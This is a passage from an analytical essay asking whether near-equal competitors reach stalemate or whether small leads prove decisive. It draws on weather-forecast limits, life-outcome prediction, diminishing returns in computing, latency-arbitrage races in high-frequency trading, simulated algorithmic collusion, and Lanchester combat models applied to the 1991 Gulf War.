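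Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute and beat the most accurate conventional systems of its type on 90% of 1,380 measures. Vonich and Hakim ran a forecast from recorded weather and compared it with what happened next. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly to reduce the error and repeated the process, gradually extending the comparison from two days to 14.

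They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts had 86% less error on average, and the smallest reduction was 77%. For 61 of the starting times, they extended the comparison to 32 days. Those forecasts still detectably resembled the real weather after 33 days, and by a common standard they were useful for 27.5 days.

These forecasts were made in hindsight, because Vonich and Hakim only know how to find the right adjustments by using the weather that followed. But the adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in estimates of the atmosphere. This may mean that sufficiently accurate measurements would allow useful forecasts a month ahead.

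The adjustments could also have been compensating for flaws in GraphCast. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into another model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by an average of 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. Pangu-Weather can use only part of the adjusted data, which may explain some of the difference.

Vonich and Hakim's later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), weakens the case for a longer limit. They left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself. Across 36 starting dates, this reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% for adjusting the starting conditions. Because adjusting the model works almost as well as adjusting the starting conditions, a better fit doesn't show which of them was wrong.

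Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if Pangu-Weather's forecast improved too. On one standard measure, those changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31%, compared with 79% for unrestricted changes. They now doubt that their 30-day result is evidence of a longer natural limit. Some of it may be overfitting, meaning a match to the accidents of one stretch of weather rather than anything general.

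The two-week limit therefore still holds for real forecasts, though nobody has settled whether it is fundamental. Either way, a country with much better measurements could forecast the weather better than a rival with an equally good model.

### Predicting children's lives

Social scientists have looked for a similar limit in predicting people's lives. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues describe a contest in which 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American families. The data came from the Fragile Families study, which had followed the families since their children were born. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the prediction technique.

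That looks like a ceiling, since teams with different methods failed on the same families. *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2024) investigates why, using one of the six outcomes, school grades at age 15. The best entry had scored 0.19 on that outcome, where 0 means predicting the average for everyone and 1 means perfect prediction.

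They divide the error into two parts. Irreducible error comes from differences between children who look identical in the data, and no algorithm can remove it without other data. Learning error is the gap between the prediction and the true average for such a group, and more examples or a better method could reduce it.

The teams had 12,942 pieces of information about each child up to age nine, but only 2,121 children to learn from. Even if each piece were just a yes-or-no answer, there would be 2^12,942 possible combinations, far more than the number of people who have ever lived, so no team could observe the average grade for each combination. The score of 0.19 could therefore reflect too few children as well as missing facts about them, and it doesn't show how much of the error is irreducible.

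Lundberg and colleagues also interviewed 40 of the families. A boy they call Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He attended an online school, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he often played video games instead of doing schoolwork. His mother ended the arrangement and his grades recovered. Another child's father died after the researchers had collected the data used for prediction. The interviews didn't reveal any small set of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

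A current AI system might do better than the contest's teams if it already knew a lot about how children's lives tend to go, because that knowledge could reduce the learning error. But it still couldn't learn about Charles's future basement from a survey done when he was nine.

### Where more intelligence helps

A commenter on an online forum suggests separating three quantities that people tend to confuse: the uncertainty that will remain whatever anyone does (noise), the uncertainty that a forecaster can remove, and the data, expertise and effort needed to remove it. The benefit of intelligence then depends on the ratio of the second to the third. In archaeology, for example, establishing one small fact about the distant past can take enormous expertise. Such a field can have a very high skill ceiling, yet more intelligence may have only a modest effect.

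In the private poll example, a forecaster who knows nothing predicts 0.5 and has an expected score of 0.25. Reading the newspapers can lower that score by 0.04, and seeing the poll can lower it by another 0.0625. Whether a smarter forecaster gains much from the poll depends on what it costs and how hard it is to interpret.

The comment is about how much intelligence helps, but the cost of removing the uncertainty also affects who keeps a lead. If it is cheap, every competent rival will do it and they will end up level, but only a few can afford a fleet of satellites or years of fieldwork. A domain where intelligence seems to bring small returns may therefore still have a clear and lasting leader.

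### Whether people are already near the limit

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the bolder claim that people are already close to the limit in some important tasks, including forecasting and persuasion. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the systems, so an AI system could not remove them by improving its own design.

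The claim has two parts. The first is that forecasting has a limit outside the forecaster, and the arithmetic of the Brier score supports this. In the earlier example, self-improvement can't lower the 0.21 unless it also brings in new information. The second is that trained people are near the limit. This part needs evidence about people, because a limit of 0.21 is compatible both with people who forecast 0.6 and score 0.22 and with people who forecast 0.4 and score 0.30.

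*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compares people with OpenAI's GPT-4o on 100 scientific advances in AI, giving both the same evidence. People were better at judging whether an advance was feasible, how it would work and when it would happen. On timing, they scored 0.65 and GPT-4o scored 0.54. Many of the advances had already happened when the people took part, so half-remembered news may have helped them, even though they were told to skip any advance they recognised.

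This result shows that people could find something in the evidence that GPT-4o missed, but not that they found everything, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument requires. GPT-4o also dates from 2024 and is well behind the models of late 2026, and predicting AI research is different from predicting elections.

*AI is not normal technology* disagrees and describes the predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be false. The second part of that claim is a forecast, and neither it nor GPT-4o's defeat settles whether current systems can beat trained teams. A good test would ask both sides about future events, give them the same information, and include hundreds of questions so that it could detect small differences. A clear win for AI would refute the claim that people are near the limit, but a tie would be harder to interpret because both sides might be making the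 same mistakes.

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about accuracy, AI systems could still have an advantage in quantity. A team that spends a day on each question can't compete with a system that answers thousands equally well in the same time. Two equally accurate rival systems could also differ in how many questions they can answer.

### Diminishing returns

Other arguments for a levelling-off start from trends in computing. In early 2018, Felten wrote a series of posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy about the idea that self-improving AI would set off an "intelligence explosion". He pointed out that computing power had grown by about 60% a year for decades and that chess algorithms had improved at a similar exponential rate, yet the Elo ratings of the best engines had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years.

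Felten argued that there will be no intelligence explosion if designing better AI systems is like chess. If a system's intelligence grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its current intelligence, then its intelligence after time T is roughly proportional to T log T, which grows only slightly faster than a straight line. He thought it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns of this kind, but he didn't claim to know.

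Some readers objected that Elo is already a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score ten times as much, and a player rated 800 points above, a hundred times as much. In CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*, Felten accepts that someone could define a rating, which he calls ExpElo, by raising a fixed number to the power of the Elo rating. It would give the same predictions, but its graph would curve upwards exponentially. If ExpElo rose tenfold for every 400 Elo points, his figure of about 50 Elo points a year would mean growth of 33% a year.

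Felten replies that anyone can turn a straight line into an exponential curve by rescaling it, so the question is which scale is most natural. He prefers Elo because chess officials chose it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes that are each 200 points wide. One reader answered that chess results only rank players, so any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten conceded that this was arguably correct for chess but said that other tasks do have a natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. Another reader pointed out that such measures have a fixed maximum, so progress on them has to slow as only the hard cases remain. On a graph, this limit of the test can easily look like a limit on the technology.

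The dispute over scales matters less for conflicts between rivals, because Elo differences predict results directly. With steady growth of 50 points a year, an engine one year ahead of its rival scores about 57% against it, and one four years ahead scores about 76%. Those figures stay the same however strong both engines become, so steady growth doesn't erode a lead.

The same holds for diminishing returns more generally. Suppose that performance is a × log C, where C is the computing power a system uses and a is a constant. If two rivals use C₁ and C₂, the lead is

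a × log C₁ − a × log C₂ = a × log(C₁/C₂)

The lead depends only on the ratio of the two rivals' computing power. A rival with ten times as much computing power keeps the same lead whether the other has a thousand chips or a million. Unlike a ceiling, which eliminates the lead, diminishing returns only make it harder to extend.

Felten also expected chess to have a ceiling. If an engine makes a mistake that changes the result in at most half its games against a perfect player, it draws the rest and scores at least 25%. By the Elo formula, that puts it at most about 200 points below the perfect player. Using research by Ken Regan, Felten put the rating of perfect play at around 3,600 and expected engines to level off within a few years.

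That was too early, because the Stockfish of 2024 was still clearly better than the version released three years before. His reasoning that chess has a ceiling was sound, but estimates of where that ceiling lies have been unreliable, even though the game has fixed rules. Estimates for open-ended domains deserve much less confidence.

Michael Morehouse, a reader, asked why progress could not be explosive if it "stops growing up and starts growing out". Once a machine plays nearly perfectly, people can make as many copies as they like. Felten answered that nobody wants endless chess machines, but Morehouse replied that people would want endless copies of a brilliant stock-picker. If rivals have reached the same ceiling of quality, the one that can run more copies may therefore still win.

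Thorstad extends Felten's kind of argument beyond chess. He cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance improved at best linearly while computing power grew exponentially. He also notes that the best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent, which he thinks many readers will find implausible.

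The pattern has a plausible explanation in chess and weather forecasting. Looking one move further ahead multiplies the number of positions to examine, and forecasting further ahead requires much smaller errors in the initial measurements. It is less clear that inventing a weapon or a drug gets harder in the same way. Thorstad challenges anyone who disagrees to find performance measures that grow exponentially, but Felten's readers had already shown that whether a measure grows exponentially depends partly on the choice of scale.

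Thorstad also argues that good ideas become harder to find and that bottlenecks hold back growth. If nine-tenths of a process can speed up without limit but the rest can't speed up at all, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This could cap the speed of research if, say, experiments took a fixed time. But Thorstad is arguing against the claim that AI will improve explosively. He doesn't argue that rivals will become equal, and a bottleneck could favour whichever rival removed it first.

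### How far away the physical limits are

Physical limits must eventually stop the growth of computing. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates how much room for growth is left in effective compute, a measure that counts software improvements as extra computing power. A method that needs half as many calculations for the same result counts as a doubling. Forethought labels the document a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

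| Source of improvement | Estimated room for growth |
|---|---|
| Better software | about 10^12 times |
| Better chip technology | about 10^6 times |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 10^5 times |
| More chips, using all the sun's energy | about 10^14 times |

The software figure starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs 10^24 calculations during a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumes that training a future model, which it calls GPT-6, would take 10^29. If each calculation were equally useful, the model would learn 100,000 times less efficiently than a person. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might add a further factor of between 10^4 and 10^10. Multiplied together, these factors give between 10^9 and 10^15, a millionfold range, and Forethought takes the midpoint.

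The chip estimate relies on Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that ordinary computing needs to erase one bit of information. Forethought calculates that chips could perform about 3 × 10^19 calculations per joule, compared with about 10^13 today. Current chip designs could become only about 200 times more efficient, so most of the improvement would require new technology. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

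For chip production on Earth, Forethought assumes that AI's share of electricity could rise 100-fold and that solar power could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy now captures. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives about 10^23. Forethought leaves out human constraints such as regulation and accepts that diminishing returns could slow progress long before these limits are reached.

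Physical limits alone are unlikely to bring rivals level soon, even if these figures are wrong by several factors of ten. But the figures describe computing power rather than results, and what the extra computing would achieve depends on the task. On Felten's figures, with hardware and algorithms each improving by about 60% a year, each tenfold increase in effective compute came with a gain of roughly 120 Elo points. In a contest with the same returns and no ceiling, the software improvements Forethought estimates would alone add more than 1,400 points, enough to win almost every game against a system without them.

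In a task limited by information, the same increase might help very little. If the information in the newspapers supports a probability of 0.7, a trillion times more computing power won't raise it to 0.95, but a good poll might.

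## How a small lead can take the whole prize: trading

How much a small lead matters depends on the rules of the contest, even when all the competitors are fast, accurate machines. A slightly better chess engine usually only draws from a balanced position. On a stock exchange, a firm whose order arrives a few millionths of a second before its rivals' can take the whole profit.

### Turning strength into a chance of winning

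Economists describe this link with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' strengths into their chances of winning a prize. The best-known one comes from Gordon Tullock, whose 1980 model *Tournaments with a Standard* (2024) describes as arguably the most popular for winner-take-all contests. If two competitors have strengths x and y, the first wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

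Strength here could mean money, soldiers or speed. The exponent r sets how much strength affects the outcome. When r is zero, the contest is a coin toss, and as r grows, the stronger side wins more reliably. If one competitor has a 5% lead, its strength x is 1.05 and its rival's strength y is 1.

| r | Stronger side wins | Elo lead with the same expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 51% | 8 |
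| 20 | 73% | 170 |
| 100 | 99% | 848 |

Elo's formula is the same contest success function as Tullock's with r = 1, if a player's strength is defined as 10^(rating/400). The value of r depends on how strength is measured, because squaring everyone's strength and halving r would leave every prediction unchanged. So r is meaningful only when strength has a natural unit, such as dollars or microseconds.

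In Tullock's formula, the chance of winning depends only on the ratio of the two sides' strengths, so a 5% lead helps a large firm against a large rival as much as a small firm against a small one. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) adds the assumption that the winner takes both sides' resources. If one side has two units, the other has one, and the exponent r is 1, the richer side gains one unit two-thirds of the time and loses two units the rest of the time, so it breaks even on average. If r is 2, it wins 80% of the time and gains 0.4 units on average. If r is below 1, it loses on average. So when r is above 1 and each prize strengthens the winner for the next contest, leads tend to grow.

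The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared this ratio form with one in which the difference between the strengths counts. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) gives a general formula, f(x)/(f(x) + f(y)), where f can be any continuous increasing function. If f(x) is e^(kx), the chance of winning becomes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x−y)))

If k = 0.02, a side with 105 units beats a side with 100 units 52% of the time. If both have ten times as much, the lead is still 5%, but the larger side wins 73% of the time. Under this form, the same percentage lead becomes more decisive as both rivals grow.

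None of these formulas allows a draw, but *Optimal tie-breaking rules* (2023) covers some that do. In one, the first side wins with probability x^(rk)/(x^r + y^r)^k, the second side's chance is the same formula with x and y swapped, and any other result is a tie. With k = 1 there are no ties. With k = 4, equal competitors tie 87.5% of the time, and if r = 20, a side with a 5% lead wins 28% of contests, loses 0.6% and ties the rest. That is close to the pattern between chess engines, but in trading somebody nearly always gets the prize.

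### A race for an out-of-date price

Latency is delay, and latency arbitrage is a way to profit from prices that are briefly out of date. It works like this:

1. A trading firm has a standing offer to sell shares in a fund at $100.00. The fund tracks the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.
2. News breaks, and the price of futures contracts on the same index jumps in Chicago. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05.
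3. Several firms see the jump at almost the same moment. The seller sends a message to cancel its offer, while the others send orders to buy at $100.00.
4. The exchange processes the messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buyer's order comes first, that buyer gains five cents a share at the seller's expense. The others get a message that they were too late.

The news is public, and every firm understands it equally well. A firm that arrives first by a full second earns no more than one that arrives first by a billionth of a second. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, point out that somebody would collect the profit even if all the firms saw the news at exactly the same time and used identical technology. Chance would then decide the winner, whereas perfectly equal rivals in chess usually draw.

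Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim studied arbitrage opportunities between S&P 500 futures and a fund that tracks the index as trading firms got faster. According to the Richmond Fed, they found that the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the median profitability stayed constant. They estimated that this one trade was worth about $75 million a year.

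The prize depends on how far the price moves, so it didn't shrink as trading got faster. Each firm still had to keep up with its rivals. A firm that reacted in 50 milliseconds could have won many races in 2005, but by 2011 most openings would have closed long before it reacted.

### What the exchange's records show

Ordinary market data lists trades and standing offers but leaves out failed attempts, so researchers can't see who lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the London Stock Exchange's record of every message for 43 trading days in autumn 2015, about 2.2 billion messages. They counted a race when at least two participants went for the same price, at least one succeeded and at least one failed, and the second acted too soon to have been reacting to the first.

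Shares in the 100 largest companies averaged 537 races a day each, or about one a minute. The most common winning margin was between 5 and 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the median was 46 microseconds. The races in an average share took a total of 0.043 seconds a day but accounted for 22% of the value traded.

The margins were so small that in about 4% of races, the winning message had reached the exchange after the losing one. This can happen because each message passes through one of several entry computers before the exchange processes it, and each computer adds a slightly different delay. A tiny lead in arrival time therefore improves a firm's odds without guaranteeing the prize, so r is very high but not infinite.

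A single race was worth about £2 on average, and about a fifth of races showed a loss one second later. But the races were so frequent that Aquilina and colleagues put the total at about £60 million a year in Britain. For share trading worldwide, they estimate about $5 billion a year, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. The worldwide figure is much less certain because it assumes that other markets resemble London's. The races cost other investors roughly £5 for every £100,000 traded.

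The same thing happens in dark pools, which are trading venues that hide their offers and often take their prices from an exchange. Markets Media's *Sharks in the dark* reports a study in which at least 4% of dark-pool trading took place at out-of-date prices.

### Near-equals share the wins, and slower firms get little

Three firms won just over half of the London races in the largest companies' shares. The table shows how often each won, how often it was the first to fail, and its wins as a share of its wins and first failures combined.

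| Firm | Won | First to fail | Wins as a share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 18% | 54% |
| 2 | 18% | 27% | 40% |
| 3 | 15% | 19% | 44% |

Even the most successful firm won only slightly more of these races than it lost. Yet the top six won 82% of all races, and firms outside the top ten won very few. A high r can produce both patterns. With r = 100, a competitor with a 0.2% lead wins 55% of the time, while one that is 5% behind wins less than 1%. Firms may also specialise in different kinds of news, which would let several share the wins even if each was clearly the fastest in its own specialty.

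In *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, Baron, Brogaard and colleagues (2017) tested how much a firm's speed ranking is worth. They studied trading in 25 large Swedish shares from 2010 to 2014 by 16 high-frequency firms, which use computers to trade in fractions of a second. They estimated each firm's speed from its quickest reactions after another trader accepted one of its standing offers.

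Firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day. A place in the top five added about 15,500 kronor, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm therefore earned nearly five times as much as the slow ones. After accounting for rank, Baron and colleagues found no clear effect of absolute speed. The fastest firms got to more of the profitable trades but didn't earn more per krona traded, so they probably weren't better at judging what shares were worth.

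In the Swedish data, revenue stayed concentrated even as the leading firms became closer in speed. In 2010, the fastest firm's quickest reactions took about 62 microseconds, while the figure for the top five as a group was over 1,280. By 2014, the fastest was down to about 10 microseconds, and the rest of the top five had nearly caught up. Over the five years, Baron and colleagues found no significant trend in the concentration of revenue, which stayed at about the level of an industry with three equal firms.

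Firms that earned more in one month also tended to earn more in the next. Baron and colleagues put this persistence at 0.63 for monthly revenue and 0.24 for daily revenue, where 0 means none and 1 means perfect persistence. If each firm's skill were constant and its luck independent from day to day, luck would largely cancel out over a month, and the daily figure would imply a monthly one of about 0.87. The actual monthly figure is lower, so some of the advantage probably moves between firms over a few months. Even so, past success predicts future success much better for these firms than for fund managers.

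These figures measure revenue, not how long a firm stays fastest, and speed rankings can change. The Stockholm exchange offered faster connections in 2011 and again in 2012, and some firms used them better than others. Across the two upgrades, Baron and colleagues count three cases of a firm rising in the speed ranking and four of a firm falling. The firms that rose improved their revenue more, though seven cases are too few to be sure why. New entrants were usually slower, earned less and were more likely to leave the market.

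*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014) reports a similar pattern in the United States, where revenue in S&P 500 futures went persistently and disproportionately to the top firms. All these measurements are more than a decade old, but firms have kept competing on speed. Global Trading's *The need for speed* describes firms that start sending an order before they have finished receiving the market message that prompts it.

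### Profits that shrink when rivals learn about them

Most investors look for information that others lack, rather than competing to be first with public news, and competition reduces the profit from that information. In 1980, Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz argued that competition can't eliminate this profit entirely. If prices already reflected everything worth knowing, nobody could profit from research, so nobody would pay for it. Prices would then stop reflecting new information, and research would become profitable again.

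Suppose pricing mistakes in some market are worth $10 million a year, firms looking for them share the money equally, and research costs each firm $1 million a year. Firms enter until there are ten, at which point each just covers its costs. A firm that could do the same research for $200,000 would keep $800,000 a year. In practice, the mistakes would also shrink as more firms looked for them, but some would have to remain to pay for the research.

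If AI made research much cheaper for everyone, prices should become more accurate and the remaining profits smaller. Equally capable firms would then earn little from their skill, which resembles a stalemate. But a firm with lower costs or a source of information that others can't buy would still earn more than its rivals.

Trading strategies lose much of their value once they are published. In 2016, David McLean and Jeffrey Pontiff reported on 97 characteristics that academic studies had found to predict share returns. Returns from trading on them were 26% lower between the end of the period each study covered and its publication, and 58% lower after publication. Flukes in the original data could explain at most the 26% drop. McLean and Pontiff attribute the further fall to investors who learned about the strategies and traded on them.

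Latency arbitrage has lasted better because knowing how it works isn't enough to profit from it. When investors read that a certain kind of share is underpriced, a thousand of them can buy it the next morning. Anyone can also read how to profit from out-of-date prices, but only one firm can be first to each. Copying a leader's methods therefore removes a lead in knowledge more easily than a lead in speed, because a follower who becomes equally fast will still be first only some of the time.

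### Algorithms that learn to hold back

Capable rivals may also stop competing with each other. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated traders that have some information about an asset's true value and learn how much to trade by trial and error. Yang (2025), in slides discussing the work, explains that the traders use Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation. The traders play the same trading game repeatedly.

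Large orders in this game move the price towards the asset's true value and so reveal what the traders know. A trader who buys more gets a larger share of the profit but also worsens the price for the others. When everyone competes hard, they all earn less than if they all held back. The simulated traders learned to hold back and earned more than they would have by competing hard, even though nobody had programmed them to cooperate and they couldn't communicate.

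Part of the explanation is the threat of punishment. Suppose each trader earns 4 a round when all compete and 5 when all hold back, and one who trades aggressively while the others hold back earns 7. Cheating in this way gains 2 in the first round. If the others respond by competing hard for the next three rounds, the cheater loses 1 in each and ends up 1 worse off overall. The traders don't need to identify the cheater, because an unusual price is enough to trigger the response.

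The abstract of an October 2023 version of the study also lists biased learning as a cause. An algorithm may lose money on an aggressive trade through bad luck and learn to treat such trades as unprofitable. If it stops making them, it gets no new results to correct the error. Several algorithms with the same bias will all trade less aggressively, and all will profit.

A more capable trader would probably explore more carefully, discover that its rivals were holding back by mistake, and take advantage of them. It would not have the same reason to abandon restraint enforced by punishment, because cheating would lose it more money than it gained.

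Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion", which he takes to mean a secret agreement, because Dou and colleagues themselves say that the traders made no agreement. His complaint about the word is fair and matters for the law, but other investors get worse prices whatever people call the conduct. A stronger reason for caution is that the evidence comes from simulations with a simple learning method, so it doesn't show that trading systems on real exchanges behave this way.

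This restraint is a kind of truce that lets both traders profit at other investors' expense. Chess engines could not reach such a truce, because a chess game has no third party for both sides to gain from. The traders' truce also depends on meeting again, since nobody can punish a rival after a single decisive contest.

### Changing the rules of the race

An exchange can make small leads in speed almost worthless. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. With an interval of a tenth of a second, a firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival benefits only if news comes so late in the interval that its own order gets in and the rival's doesn't. If news is equally likely at any moment, that happens about once in 10,000 times.

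The rest of the time, both orders enter the same auction, and the firms must outbid each other. In the earlier example, each would pay up to $100.05, so competition pushes the price close to that and the seller loses very little. The slides for *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* describe this as replacing competition on speed with competition on price. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating latency arbitrage would cut the market's cost of liquidity, roughly what investors pay to trade immediately, by 17%.

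With this change, r falls almost to zero for speed, although the firms and their computers are the same. It doesn't fall for judgement, because a firm that correctly values the shares at $100.05 will still outbid one that values them at $100.03. The auction makes better judgement more important, because a firm can no longer win just by acting first on what everyone knows.

Trading is therefore good evidence against a general link between capability and stalemate. The leading firms were within microseconds of one another, but races to trade still produced a winner about once a minute in each large company's shares. If the firms all reached the physical limit of speed, they would share the wins evenly over time, but each race would still have a winner.

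Trading is weaker evidence that a small lead will bring lasting dominance elsewhere. Few real conflicts have an authority that ranks rivals by arrival time and gives everything to the first. Trading firms also compete so often that a small advantage produces a reliable profit. The trading firm Virtu reported only one losing day in 1,238, though its chief executive said about 51% to 52% of its trades made money. If trades were independent and equal in size, and 51.5% of them made money, about 11,000 trades a day would produce that record. A rival with the same advantage in a single contest would lose almost half the time.

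The prizes are also small. The fastest firm's 51,000 kronor a day came to about $6,500 at the exchange rate of late 2014. Winning one race helps a firm in the next only by giving it money to spend on faster equipment. About half of the Swedish high-frequency firms reacted much more slowly than the leaders, and firms could stay in business without being among the fastest.

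## War: whether superior quality lasts against a near-peer

A slight lead in quality is less decisive in war than a slight lead in speed is on a financial exchange. A better army can lose to a larger one, and a better weapon keeps its advantage only until the enemy copies or counters it. A lead in quality therefore has to be large enough to outweigh the enemy's numbers and last long enough to be useful. Both are hardest to achieve against a near-peer, a rival close enough in overall strength that the outcome is uncertain.

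### How many soldiers quality can replace

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published a simple model of how two forces wear each other down. Let A and B be the number of units on each side. Each unit of A destroys a enemy units a day, and each unit of B destroys b, so

dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating both sides shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle (MacKay, 2005, *Lanchester combat models*). The difference never changes sign, so only the side with the larger term at the start can win. Under this result, known as Lanchester's square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers.

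If 1,000 soldiers are each twice as effective as the enemy's, their strength is 2 × 1,000², or two million, which an enemy with 1,414 soldiers can match. The number of soldiers is squared because a larger army does more damage and also spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. An army outnumbered two to one therefore needs soldiers four times as effective to match its enemy.

Tactics can change this result. In MacKay's example, one side has twice as many units, but the other side's units are three times as effective. If everyone fights at once, the larger side wins, because two squared is more than three. But if the smaller side can fight the two halves of the enemy one after the other, it destroys both and keeps 58% of its own units.

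In the model, even a slight advantage in strength wins a battle fought to the end, whereas a slight advantage in chess can still end in a draw. If 1,000 soldiers fight 990 equally good ones to the end, the larger side wins with 141 left. According to *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts* (2008), only exactly equal strength prevents a win, and both armies then dwindle towards nothing.

The square law assumes that every unit can fire at any enemy unit and immediately switches to another when its target is destroyed, that effectiveness never changes, and that nobody retreats. If soldiers fight one against one, or guns fire blindly into an area, Lanchester's linear law applies instead, and strength is effectiveness multiplied by numbers. MacKay adds that a small, technologically superior force facing a crowd may at first fight under something close to the linear law, because the small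 force has plenty of targets while most of the crowd can't use its weapons.

The best-known evidence for the square law comes from the American invasion of the Japanese island of Iwo Jima in 1945. *Revisiting Engel’s Verification of Lanchester’s Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) compared several models with the daily number of American troops in action. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the square law scored 0.99 and the linear law scored 0.90, but a wide range of other formulas scored above 0.99. The daily Japanese numbers also came from the model, not from records, which made a good fit easier to get.

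In the fitted square law, each Japanese defender was about five times as effective as each attacker, presumably helped by fortifications. The Americans landed about 73,000 troops against 21,500, or 3.4 times as many. The square of 3.4 is about 11.5, so their numbers more than offset the defenders' fivefold advantage.

Lanchester's equations fit other battles badly. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) found that none of the basic laws described either of those Second World War battles well or did consistently better than the others. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) also rejected both the square and linear laws. In *Lanchester equations have been weighed* (2016), The Dupuy Institute, which compiled much of the data, counts nine tests in a row that failed to establish the square law.

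MacKay expects poor fits because battles in which everyone fires at everyone rarely produce good records, and the battles with good records were usually many small engagements. This reasonably defends using the model to think about tactics, but it doesn't provide a reliable estimate of how much quality can make up for smaller numbers. MacKay cites Hartley's analysis of a range of battles, which implies that strength grows with numbers to the power of only 0.7. The table shows how much the exponent matters.

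| Strength grows with | Numbers needed to match troops twice as effective | Numbers needed to match troops nine times as effective |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers squared | 1.41 times | 3 times |
| Numbers | 2 times | 9 times |
| Numbers to the power of 0.7 | 2.7 times | 23 times |

### How Iraq lost in 1991

In the Gulf War of 1991, a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. The coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in its one-sided victory of 1967. Many people concluded that new technology had made armies with older weapons helpless.

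The political scientist Stephen Biddle disagreed in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He points out that American marines mostly used tanks from the 1960s, without the latest armour or thermal sights, which detect heat through dust and darkness, yet lost fewer tanks than the US Army. At the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, units with the newest American tanks almost always lost mock battles to a skilled force that simulated Iraq's T-72s. Poor Iraqi skill can't be the full explanation either, because equally unskilled armies had inflicted much heavier losses in earlier wars.

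Biddle argues that Iraqi mistakes gave the new technology its opportunities. Even the elite Republican Guard piled sand around its tanks instead of digging them into the ground. The piles showed attackers where the tanks were and barely slowed American shells. Weeks of bombing had also taught crews to shelter outside their vehicles, so they needed warning of a ground attack, which their observation posts failed to give.

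He tested the idea with a computer reconstruction of the Battle of 73 Easting, in which an American regiment destroyed an Iraqi brigade. Analysts could rerun the battle with either side's mistakes corrected or with some of the American technology removed.

| American technology | Iraqi mistakes | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| All | Poor positions and no warning | 2 |
| All | No warning | 5 |
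| All | Poor positions | about 2 |
| All | Neither | almost 50 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions and no warning | 16 |
| No thermal sights | Poor positions | 39 |
| No thermal sights or control of the air | Poor positions and no warning | 40 |

With both Iraqi mistakes corrected, the Americans lost more than 70% of their vehicles, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. American skill mattered too, since attackers who arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation lost more than 25 vehicles even against a defence that made both mistakes.

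Better weapons shrank what the chess model calls the defender's draw margin. The simulated Iraqis could make one mistake and still do serious damage when the attacker lacked thermal sights, but against the full technology, one mistake was enough to let the attacker win with few losses. Biddle concludes that new weapons widen the gap between skilled and unskilled armies but may change little between equally skilled ones. If he is right, a lead in equipment should matter less against a near-peer that makes almost no serious mistakes.

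That is a demanding condition. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) explains that the corrected defence in the simulation had American-quality crews in Iraqi vehicles, so it differed from the real Iraqi army by more than the removal of two bad habits. The simulation also covers one battle in open desert, which makes its numbers a poor guide to losses elsewhere.

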